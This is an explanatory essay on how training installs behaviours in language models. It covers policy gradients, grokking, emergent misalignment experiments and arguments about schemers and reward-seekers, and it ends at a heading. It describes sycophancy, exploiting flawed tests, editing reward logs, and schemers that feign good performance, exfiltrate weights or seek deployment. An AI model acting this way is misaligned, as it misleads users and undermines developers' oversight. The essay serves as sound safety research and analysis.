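# Why training installs a behaviour in an AI model: efficiency, selection or reinforcement

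## What training changes in a model, and three answers to why a behaviour was learned

AI chatbots get their behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. Engineers choose the data and the measure but do not write the behaviour itself. Trained models regularly do things nobody intended, such as flattering their users or exploiting errors in the tests that grade them. Researchers disagree about why training installs one behaviour and not another, partly because they use "why" to ask several different questions.

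A chatbot may correctly answer C to a multiple-choice question, but answer B when the same question is preceded by "I think the answer is B". Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models on thousands of such pairs of prompts to measure how much a user's claim affects the answer. There are three competing explanations for why a model learns to agree. The efficiency explanation is that agreeing was the simplest way for the network to score well, since repeating the user's letter requires a simpler mechanism than working out the right one. The selection explanation is that agreeing increased the quantity that training optimises, so training favoured versions of the network that agree. The reinforcement explanation is that the model happened to agree during training and received a high score,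 and the algorithm then made agreement more likely the next time.

All three answers can be partly true of one model. They still have different implications for what would have happened if training had gone differently, and experiments can test these.

### What training adjusts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Sampling one token after another produces a response. The model therefore acts as a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each situation. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a rule a policy, and training changes the policy by changing the weights.

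Training changes a model's weights by gradient descent. The developer picks a number to lower, called the loss, which measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. The algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch. To raise a quantity such as average reward, it steps the other way. The quantity it raises or lowers is the training objective. Each step depends on the current weights, and the algorithm never compares all possible networks to pick the best.

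Training usually starts with text prediction. The model reads a huge body of text, and the loss for each passage is

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token that actually came next. The loss is low when the model gave the real continuation a high probability. As Anthropic's *Persona selection model* points out, predicting text accurately involves producing realistic dialogue between people, and in plenty of real dialogue one speaker gives way to another. The result of this stage is a base model, which continues text and does not yet answer questions reliably. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning: the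 same loss, applied to curated pairs of prompts and good responses, and only to the tokens of the response.

The next stage is learning from human preferences. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that differences in score predict the raters' picks. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. The chatbot then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to raise the average score, usually minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Some developers skip the reward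 model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons. If raters prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model will tend to give those responses higher scores.

When a program can check a task's answer, it can replace the reward model. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add all the primes below 20, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer box contains 77. For code, the program runs unit tests, which are small checks that a function returns the right output for known inputs. This training may repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

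The amount of data used for each kind of training varies a good deal between models. Tülu 3, an open model from the institute Ai2, had about a million fine-tuning examples, a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand checked prompts. Later reasoning models have had far more of their training on checked tasks. Some developers in 2026, including those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, first train separate specialist models and then train one final model to match them all. The final model can therefore get a behaviour from a specialist, so its own rewards may not explain why it learned that behaviour.

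### The policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning from preferences and from checked tasks share one basic update. The model produces rollouts, that is, sampled responses or sequences of actions that receive a score. The algorithm then changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad A_i = R(x_i,y_i) - b(x_i).$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out the gradient in this whole-response form. Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to rollout $y_i$ after prompt $x_i$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ has one entry per weight, and a small step in its direction makes that rollout more likely. The advantage $A_i$ is the reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, typically an average reward for the same prompt. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction,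 a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage scales the step. The learning rate $\alpha$ scales the whole update. The sum includes only rollouts that the model produced.

Suppose the model answers one prompt four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common method calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting a baseline, the average reward of the other three answers, from its reward. The answer that earned 1 then has an advantage of 1, and each of the others has −1/3. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many algorithms also apply a single advantage to every token of a response, so a stray phrase gets the same advantage as the sentence beside it that pleased the rater.

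The formula comes from asking how to raise expected reward. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward over the policy's own responses. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ equals the average of $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over responses sampled from the policy. Subtracting a baseline from $R$ makes the estimate less noisy, and if the baseline depends only on the prompt, the average doesn't change, because the probabilities always sum to one. On average, then, the update follows the gradient of expected reward, while each term only makes one past rollout more or less likely. People who favour selection tend to describe the average and people who favour reinforcement tend to describe the terms, and both descriptions are correct.

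A very small policy makes the parts visible. Let it have two possible responses to a user's false claim, agreeing with probability $p$ and correcting the user with probability $1-p$, and let a single weight $z$ control the choice through $p = \sigma(z)$. The average update to $z$ works out as

$$\alpha\, p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{agree}} - R_{\text{correct}}).$$

With rewards of 1 for agreeing and 0.4 for correcting, and $p = 0.3$, the average step is $0.126\,\alpha$. If $p$ is 0.01 instead, the step is about a twentieth of that. The reward gap sets the direction of the change, and the speed depends heavily on how often the policy already agrees or corrects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same factor $p(1-p)$ for the total shift from the base policy's rate of agreement that ideal preference training would produce.

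The efficiency answer depends on a part of the formula that the toy policy leaves out, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. In a real network, a response depends on billions of shared weights, so this gradient depends on what the network already computes. The same advantage can therefore change one behaviour a lot and another hardly at all. A step that makes the model agree about one question also changes its responses to other questions, by an amount that the reward does not determine.

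Text prediction fits the same formula if every advantage is set to 1 and the responses come from the training text rather than the model. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model is copying that text, so there is no sampled behaviour for a reward to reinforce. A habit learned in those stages therefore needs an explanation other than reinforcement in the strict sense.

The reward is used to calculate the weight change, but it is not normally an input to the policy. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* contrasts this with the familiar picture of a dog that learns to sit because it likes the taste of biscuits. After the model produces a rollout, outside software computes a number, and the optimiser uses it to alter the weights. The next rollout starts from the altered weights, with no trace of the number in its input. A developer could write the score into the prompt, but standard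 methods do not. A model can still represent the fact that a grader exists. Its training text may have described reinforcement learning, and a coding agent can often run the tests itself and read the results.

### Four questions inside one

Biologists faced a similar confusion, and Nikolaas Tinbergen separated questions about an animal's behaviour into those about its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Tinbergen's Questions* notes that different answers to "Why does a bird sing?" can all be correct. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues proposed a science of "machine behavior" along these lines (*The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Quanta Magazine, 2019). For trained models, a slightly different division is more useful.

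Asking what produces the behaviour now means asking which computation runs when the user writes "I think the answer is B". The network might copy the user's letter, give the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, or estimate what a grader would like. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside the model that influences its actions, often only in certain contexts. The answer has to describe such patterns. This matters in practice because near-identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour after release, depending on what motivated it, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses.

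Writers on this subject often blur the terms sycophancy, reward-seeking and specification gaming. Sycophancy is affirming a user's stated or implied view even when it is false or unsound, whatever the cause. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the rate of agreement on prompts that convey a false belief. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes honest agreements among its non-sycophantic examples so that a detector cannot succeed by spotting agreement alone. Reward-seeking is choosing actions because the model expects them to score well with whatever does the grading. Specification gaming is scoring well by a solution the developer did not intend, whatever the model's reason for choosing it. Some researchers class sycophancy as specification gaming, according to *Sycophancy Claims about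 Language Models* (2025). That is reasonable where raters did score agreement highly, but it does not make the sycophantic model a reward-seeker, because a model can game the specification by copying the user's answer without any expectation about graders.

An explanation of how a model acquired a behaviour names the stage of training, the data in it and, ideally, the updates that mattered. Researchers can measure this in open models with saved checkpoints. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) find that most of the sycophancy in three such models was already in place before preference training began. Knowing the stage is not enough to identify the mechanism. A model can learn a habit during fine-tuning because the examples contained it, or because the habit was an easy way to fit examples that mostly did not contain it.

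When two behaviours earn the same reward in training, the reward cannot explain why a model learned one and not the other. The explanation has to come from the learner or from the course of its training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still went right.

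Why does one model have a behaviour when another does not? In measurements by Yang and colleagues, the final version of OLMo 3 scored 68 per cent on a test of abandoning correct answers under pushback, and SmolLM3 scored 43 per cent. Anything the two models share, such as preference training, cannot explain the gap, though it may help explain why both scores are so high. The gap has to come from a difference in the data, the reward or the network, or from chance.

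Much of the disagreement between the three answers disappears once people agree on which question they are answering. One person might say that a chatbot agrees with users because raters liked agreement, and another that it agrees because a copying circuit fires. Both can be right, because the first is explaining why training produced the behaviour and the second is explaining how the model carries it out. They disagree when both are explaining why training produced agreement rather than honest correction.

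### Changing one factor at a time

An explanation of why training produced a behaviour implies something about what training would have produced under other conditions. The three relevant conditions are the learner's inductive bias, the reward, and which behaviours the model samples, and they correspond to parts of the update formula. Researchers can test the three answers by changing one condition, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the behaviour changes as each answer predicts.

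Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. If agreement won because it was efficient, then making a rival behaviour more efficient, with the rewards and rollouts unchanged, should let the rival win. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea in a small, controlled setting. Its learner combined two fixed lookup tables. Both gave the right outputs on the training data, but only one gave the right outputs on new data. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each table counted, under a penalty on large weights. The table that generalised was slower to learn, yet it took over when it could produce its outputs with smaller weights than the other table. When the other table could use smaller weights instead, the generalising table's influence never grew. Selection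 by reward alone predicts no difference between those two runs. Nobody can set the efficiency of each behaviour by hand in a large chatbot, so the efficiency answer is hard to test there, which is a serious weakness.

Changing the reward is easier, but less informative than it looks. Suppose a developer stops rewarding agreement with false claims, and the model then agrees with them less. All three answers can explain this, because agreeing is no longer an efficient way to score well, no longer raises the objective, and is no longer reinforced. A narrower, more informative test is to give a slightly higher reward to a less efficient rival behaviour. That should be enough to install the rival if reward differences determine which behaviour the model learns, but may not be enough if efficiency does.

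The third change is to the rollouts. An experimenter can plant or remove examples of a behaviour without changing the reward function or the network. If a large bonus is attached to a response that the policy never produces, the best possible policy under the objective changes, but no term in the sum does, so the reinforcement answer predicts that nothing will happen. An account on which the objective alone fixes the result predicts that the response will eventually appear. Few defenders of selection think the objective alone is enough. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, for example, says that many current models probably finish training without certain cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

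Holding the other factors fixed takes some care. Changing the reward changes the policy, which then samples different responses, so after a few updates both the reward and the sampled responses differ. Experimenters can avoid this by training on a stored set of rollouts, but that process is less like real training. Changing the base model alters, from the first step, both the inductive bias and the behaviours available for sampling. Comparing two companies' finished chatbots makes it even harder to isolate one factor, because the data, the raters and the algorithm also differ.

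## Efficiency as the explanation

People who explain behaviour by efficiency expect that when several solutions earn the same score, training will reach one that uses few of the network's resources. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for expecting this. First, an efficient solution raises the score indirectly, since a network that handles one kind of question with few weights has more left for other tasks. Second, the training method may have an inductive bias towards efficient solutions even when they score no better than less efficient ones.

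The efficiency explanation is strongest when two behaviours earn nearly the same score. If users are right in almost every training example, for instance, a model that copies the user's answer scores nearly as well as one that works out the right answer.

### Three costs

"Cheap" needs a unit, and writers on this subject use at least three without always saying which.

A behaviour costs weights. One can count the weights it occupies, or measure their size by the norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm matters because many training methods include weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. The algorithm then minimises

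$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures the errors on the training data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two solutions with equal errors no longer tie, because the one with the smaller norm has the lower total.

A behaviour also uses computation every time the model runs. The input passes through a fixed number of layers, so steps used for one piece of reasoning delay whatever depends on its result. The term for this computational demand in discussions of AI motivation is "speed".

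The third cost is learning: how steeply the score improves as the weights move towards the behaviour, and how well the gain carries over from one task to another. The lookup-table simulation by Varma and colleagues shows how an excellent mechanism can be slow to learn. Each table's strength is a product of two numbers, $w = w_1 w_2$, so the slope for the first is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = w_2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

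If $w_2$ starts near zero, $w_1$ barely changes at first, even if the finished mechanism would greatly lower the loss. Transfer matters most for habits such as reward-seeking, which could raise the score on many tasks.

### How a generalising circuit displaces a memorising one

The best evidence for the efficiency explanation comes from grokking, which occurs in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. The network soon gets every training example right but fails on examples it has not seen. Much later, with no new data, it starts getting those right too. Varma and colleagues explain the switch as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into answers. One memorises the training examples, and the other applies the arithmetic rule.

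Both circuits produce logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Once the network gets every training answer right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by increasing the network's confidence in those answers, which takes larger logits and usually larger weights. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. When the effects of gradient descent and weight decay balance, the efficient circuit should be the stronger one.

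Their model makes this precise. Scaling every weight in a simple network of $\kappa$ layers by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^{\kappa}$, so running a circuit at strength $w$ takes a norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $P$ is its norm at strength one. If the two circuits together must supply a fixed logit $w_G + w_M$, the weight penalty is proportional to

$$w_G^{2/\kappa}P_G^2 + w_M^{2/\kappa}P_M^2.$$

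Suppose the memorising circuit needs twice the parameter norm of the generalising one to produce the same logit. The split with the smallest weight-decay penalty then gives the generalising circuit four fifths of the logit when $\kappa = 1$, and all of it when $\kappa$ is 2 or more. Efficiency can therefore lead to a mixture of the two circuits or to the generalising circuit alone.

The size of the dataset determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, whereas a circuit that computes the rule handles new examples without storing them. Memorising should be more efficient with very few examples, and computing the rule should become more efficient above some critical dataset size.

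Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to find. To isolate generalising, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that over 95 per cent of the logit norm came from the trigonometric method that networks are known to use for this task. Only the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same logit as the dataset grew. But the results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

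Their most striking test reversed grokking. They took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on a subset of the same examples. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other examples fell to nearly zero. The networks already answered every remaining training example correctly, so errors on the training data could not have driven the change. The threshold size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits alike.

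The theory also allowed for networks that end up half-way, with two evenly matched circuits. Varma and colleagues looked for these in 200 runs, on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and found at least six clear cases. In one of them, test accuracy settled at 83 per cent. This is weaker support because the theory allowed for the result but didn't require it.

Later work has mostly kept the idea that memorising and generalising solutions compete, but has revised how their efficiency is measured. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that after memorisation, gradient descent effectively minimises the weight norm while keeping the loss at zero, provided the learning rate and weight decay are both vanishingly small. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 293 runs in which the delay before generalisation was inversely proportional to weight decay and grew with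 the logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' norms. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) finds a threshold in how much of the task the training data cover, which corresponds to the critical dataset size, but warns that conclusions from a single random seed can mislead.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied networks that had to combine pairs of stored facts. A memorising circuit stores every combined fact separately, while a generalising circuit stores each basic fact at most twice. The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of combined facts to basic ones, and adding more of both in the same proportion did not speed it up. The number of examples is therefore not always the right measure of how inefficient memorising is.

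Weight decay is less essential than the theory suggests. Varma and colleagues already knew of grokking without it, and guessed that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that in one statistical model the delay in generalisation can persist without weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites results in which penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights also lead to delayed generalisation. A small norm is therefore one of several kinds of efficiency that can produce the effect.

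### Why narrow bad advice produces broad misbehaviour

One experiment comes close to a choice between two circuits, although language models don't divide cleanly into two. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured the effect in three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. On 168 prompts from outside those fields, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect after reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

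Training on bad medical advice can produce a generally misaligned model, even though a model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the examples just as well. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue that this happens because general misalignment is easier to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning does not produce the narrow version, so they needed another way to get one for comparison. As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) describe in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, they suppressed general misalignment with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. They measured efficiency by the norm of the change in the weights, and general misalignment took a smaller change than narrow misalignment. The general solution was also more stable, since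 after only a little training without the penalty, the narrow model's misbehaviour spread beyond its topic again.

The change can be tiny. Kaczér and colleagues report that the same researchers induced emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters using a rank-one adapter in a few layers, an add-on that alters a weight matrix along a single direction. Such a small change is probably enough because the general solution reuses something the model already has. Wang and colleagues found that a small number of internal features account for the behaviour in GPT-4o. Turning up an existing "bad character" feature everywhere is a simpler edit than turning it up only for medical questions, which also requires linking it to the topic.

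Kaczér and colleagues used two methods to force narrow solutions in Qwen2.5-7B. One was a KL penalty, and the other was to mix in 5 per cent of extra examples of good behaviour, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than the original model did. An AI judge then scored answers to general questions and questions on the training topic. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers, each from a single training run.

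| Training data | No defence: general / on topic | KL penalty: general / on topic | Extra examples: general / on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty also reduced the narrow behaviour, which makes sense because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples themselves. The extra examples removed most of the general misbehaviour and left the narrow kind intact. So the network can represent the narrow solution, and training can find it once the general solution makes errors on part of the data. Other studies differ on how well mixing in good data works, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the difference to the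 length of the test prompts.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether training can find the narrow solution without such help. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some run would fit the data equally well with less general harm. None did so to a meaningful degree. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment rose as the training loss fell. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, though the schedules may all have led to the same solution.

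The main rival explanation is that any fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. But Kaczér and colleagues trained models on both good and bad answers in each of their four fields, and the results differed by field. Models trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, compared with 19.8 per cent for bad advice. For code, the rates were 1.3 per cent for good code and 4.0 per cent for bad. Erosion may therefore explain a fair share of the effect for code, but very little of it for medicine.

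The norm measurements show that the general solution was more efficient and that training reached it, but not that training reached it because it was more efficient. Varma and colleagues could show this causal link for grokking, because changing the amount of data changed both the relative efficiency of the solutions and which one training reached.

### Simplicity, speed and counting arguments about motives

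Some researchers apply the same reasoning to the goals of future AI systems. Carlsmith asks whether training would produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Training might instead produce a model whose goal is reward on the current task, or one whose goal is exactly what the developers rewarded. All three could earn high reward, so Carlsmith compares how efficiently each would do so.

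The simplicity argument favours schemers. Almost any ambitious long-term goal would give a model a motive to do well in training, so a huge range of such goals would work, and training can arrive at one that takes very few weights to store. The other kinds of model need more specific goals.

Carlsmith doubts that the saving in weights amounts to much. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up to a million weights, a millionth of the total. Even that overstates the saving, because a capable schemer must understand honesty and reward anyway, so extra weights are needed only to make one concept the goal. A label that picks out one of $2^{50}$ concepts needs 50 bits, so at one weight per bit the saving is at most about 50 weights.

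A schemer is at a disadvantage on speed, because it has to work out that good performance serves its distant goal and keep checking whether to act on that goal yet. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and uses ten of them to decide to perform well. That is 0.1 per cent of its sequential computation, compared with a saving of 0.0001 per cent of its weights. Carlsmith concludes that the speed disadvantage probably outweighs the simplicity benefit. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much saving one per cent of either resource would increase reward, and a model could do some of this reasoning in parallel with its other work.

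Counting arguments often appear alongside simplicity arguments but do not depend on efficiency. The argument is that many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest high performance, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith objects that this treats training as a random draw. If Bob prefers Mexican food, knowing that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one does little to predict where he will eat. Even if schemers outnumbered the alternatives by $2^{100}$ to one, a process that halved the number of candidates at each step would need only 100 steps to overcome that ratio, and large training runs have many more steps than that.

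Grokking gives a concrete example of the same mistake. With $N$ held-out sums and 113 possible answers to each, $113^N$ functions fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them is addition, yet training finds it. Carlsmith keeps a weaker version of the counting argument: if there are many ways to end up with a schemer, and no strong reason why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves serious weight. He presents this as a reason to be unsure which kind of model training favours.

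### Where efficiency stops explaining

Giving the same reply to every prompt would be cheaper than anything a chatbot now does, but developers' training does not produce it because it scores terribly. Efficiency can rank behaviours only once there is an objective to say what they must achieve. With weight decay, the exchange rate between the two is explicit. A cheaper solution $B$ has a lower total than a better-fitting solution $A$ when

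$$L_{\text{fit}}(B) - L_{\text{fit}}(A) < \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert\theta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_B\rVert^2\right).$$

A smaller norm can make up for only a small loss of fit. The extra examples in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment probably worked by making general misbehaviour fit the data too badly for its smaller norm to make up for it.

The ranking also depends on how efficiency is measured. In grokking, the memorising circuit is easier to learn than the generalising circuit but requires a larger weight norm. Both facts are needed to explain what happens, and which circuit dominates depends on when training stops. The training algorithm affects the solution too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared eight optimisers, which are different rules for turning gradients into weight changes, on a grokking task. Only one, which rescales each neuron's weights separately, spread the solution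 across many neurons.

Efficiency can be measured in many ways, so it is easy to find a measure after training that makes the installed behaviour look efficient. Carlsmith warns about a related habit of calling an outcome "simple" when one means only that it was likely to begin with. An efficiency explanation explains something only if someone can measure efficiency without looking at which behaviour training installed. Varma and colleagues did this by measuring each circuit's efficiency in networks that contained only that circuit.

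Training may also fail to reach an efficient solution. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that models trained with plain gradient descent never grokked at settings where models trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, did so reliably, even though the task and the available low-norm solution were the same. Carlsmith raises a similar problem for scheming. Each small step of gradient descent has to improve the score, and partly developed machinery for long-term plotting may bring no benefit.

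Defenders of efficiency can accept all of this and reply that inductive bias is what breaks such ties, so the fact that the objective comes first does not count against them. In emergent misalignment, the objective leaves the choice open, and an account that mentions only the objective cannot explain why the model learns the general version. The reply is right about ties, and the remaining dispute is over how often training produces anything close to one. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting which house someone will buy when the buyer is searching hard for the lowest price but also has some other tastes that nobody understands well, and Carlsmith is inclined to look at the price.

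## Selection for the training objective as the explanation

The selection explanation holds that a model has a behaviour because of how that behaviour affected the training objective. In Carlsmith's comparison, the price of the house stands for this objective.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. If the algorithm takes a small step of size $\alpha$ along the average gradient, expected reward $J$ changes by about

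$$\Delta J \approx \alpha \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. Individual steps are noisy, and a large step can overshoot, but over thousands of steps the drift is towards higher reward.

The selection explanation is also practical because it allows predictions from the reward alone. Someone who discovers that a coding test accepts blank answers can predict, before training begins, that training will push the model towards them. An efficiency explanation would require measuring the network, and a reinforcement explanation would require knowing what the agent tried.

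### Reward as a filter on weights

Sam Ringer compares training a model to breeding dogs, rather than to training a dog with biscuits. He imagines a breeder who asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none ever got a biscuit. Reward likewise determines which weights the model ends up with. The analogy is loose because gradient descent adjusts a single network using the slope for each weight, while the breeder selects among many dogs and needs no knowledge of their brains.

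Ringer objects that a common worry about flawed rewards assumes the model wants reward. The worry is that raters sometimes approve of misleading answers, and that models will exploit this to get more reward and so become deceptive. Without that assumption, deception could still arise in two ways. A model might happen to mislead a rater who then approves, so that training makes misleading answers more likely even though the model has no aim. Or training might produce a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the rater's approval, and such a model could mislead raters on purpose.

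Ringer goes too far in saying that because the model never sees the reward, a learned goal obviously won't be to get more of it. A language model may already know about graders, and if a pattern of trying to please them leads to high-scoring actions, training can strengthen that pattern even without the model seeing the reward.

Ringer's main example is the CoinRun agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Going right earned as much reward in training as going to the coin, so Ringer finds it unsurprising that the agent learned to go right. But the biscuit picture explains the result equally well. Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the answer to a sum, and the answer is always 6. The dog will probably learn to press 6. In both cases the training examples don't distinguish between two rules, and this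 is true whether we think of the reward as a filter or an incentive.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the two rules led to different behaviour. When they put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. The selection explanation predicts this, since ignoring the coin now lost the agent some reward. A maze experiment fits the explanation less well. The agent learned to go to the top right corner, where there was always a piece of cheese. When the experimenters scattered the cheese over a larger region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though doing so no longer worked perfectly.

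### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned arguments of this kind into a general method in December 2025. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model's actions as the joint result of many cognitive patterns, each with some amount of influence. One rough way to measure a pattern's influence in a situation $x$ is to disable the pattern and see how much the policy changes:

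$$\text{influence}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{without}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities. Training selects a pattern when the pattern's influence grows.

Mallen's central claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to gain influence. The strength of this effect is the pattern's fitness. The model's other half is an "implicit prior", which covers everything else that makes a pattern likely, including habits left over from pretraining and the simplicity and speed considerations Carlsmith weighs. Mallen compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a hypothesis can fit the evidence best and still be improbable.

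Mallen works out fitness using a graph of causes and effects. In the main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both. The reward then affects how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have after release, and that influence affects what the released model does in the world. To use the graph, one identifies the actions a pattern would lead to and follows the arrows to see how much they would add to the pattern's influence.

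Suppose a pattern leads the agent to try to increase the reward figure in a log file. If the agent can edit the file directly, the figure goes up, but the reward used in training stays the same, so training does not favour the pattern. If the agent cannot edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which increases both the figure and the training reward. Whether training selects for the aim therefore depends on what the agent can do.

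Three kinds of motivation are maximally fit in this simplified graph. Fitness-seekers aim for influence after release, or for a close cause of it, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward on the current episode is only one such aim. A model might instead seek the highest return on each action, or seek to be deployed regardless of reward. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, seeking return on each action produces the same behaviour as seeking reward on the episode, so training cannot select one over the other.

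Schemers aim at something further along the graph that they could bring about once deployed. Mallen's example is a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, so it wants power and therefore deployment. Schemers may be slightly less fit than fitness-seekers in practice, because a schemer might risk its influence by trying to copy its weights out of the developer's computers, or might mistake a test for a real opportunity to attack.

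Mallen calls the last kind an optimal kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward. The coding agent might have one motive to pass whatever tests it sees and another to write things the reward model scores highly. Each motive needs to work only in its own setting. Researchers at Anthropic have produced a model that exploits flawed tests when it is coding but behaves well in chat.

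All three behave alike in training, so which one a developer gets depends on the prior and on how varied the training is, rather than on fitness. A kludge does badly in a new training environment if it has no motive suited to it. Training there strengthens any broader motive that already leads to high-scoring actions. But if a developer uses only a handful of reward functions throughout training, a kludge with one motive for each could do well on all of them.

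### Why the intended motivation is often less fit

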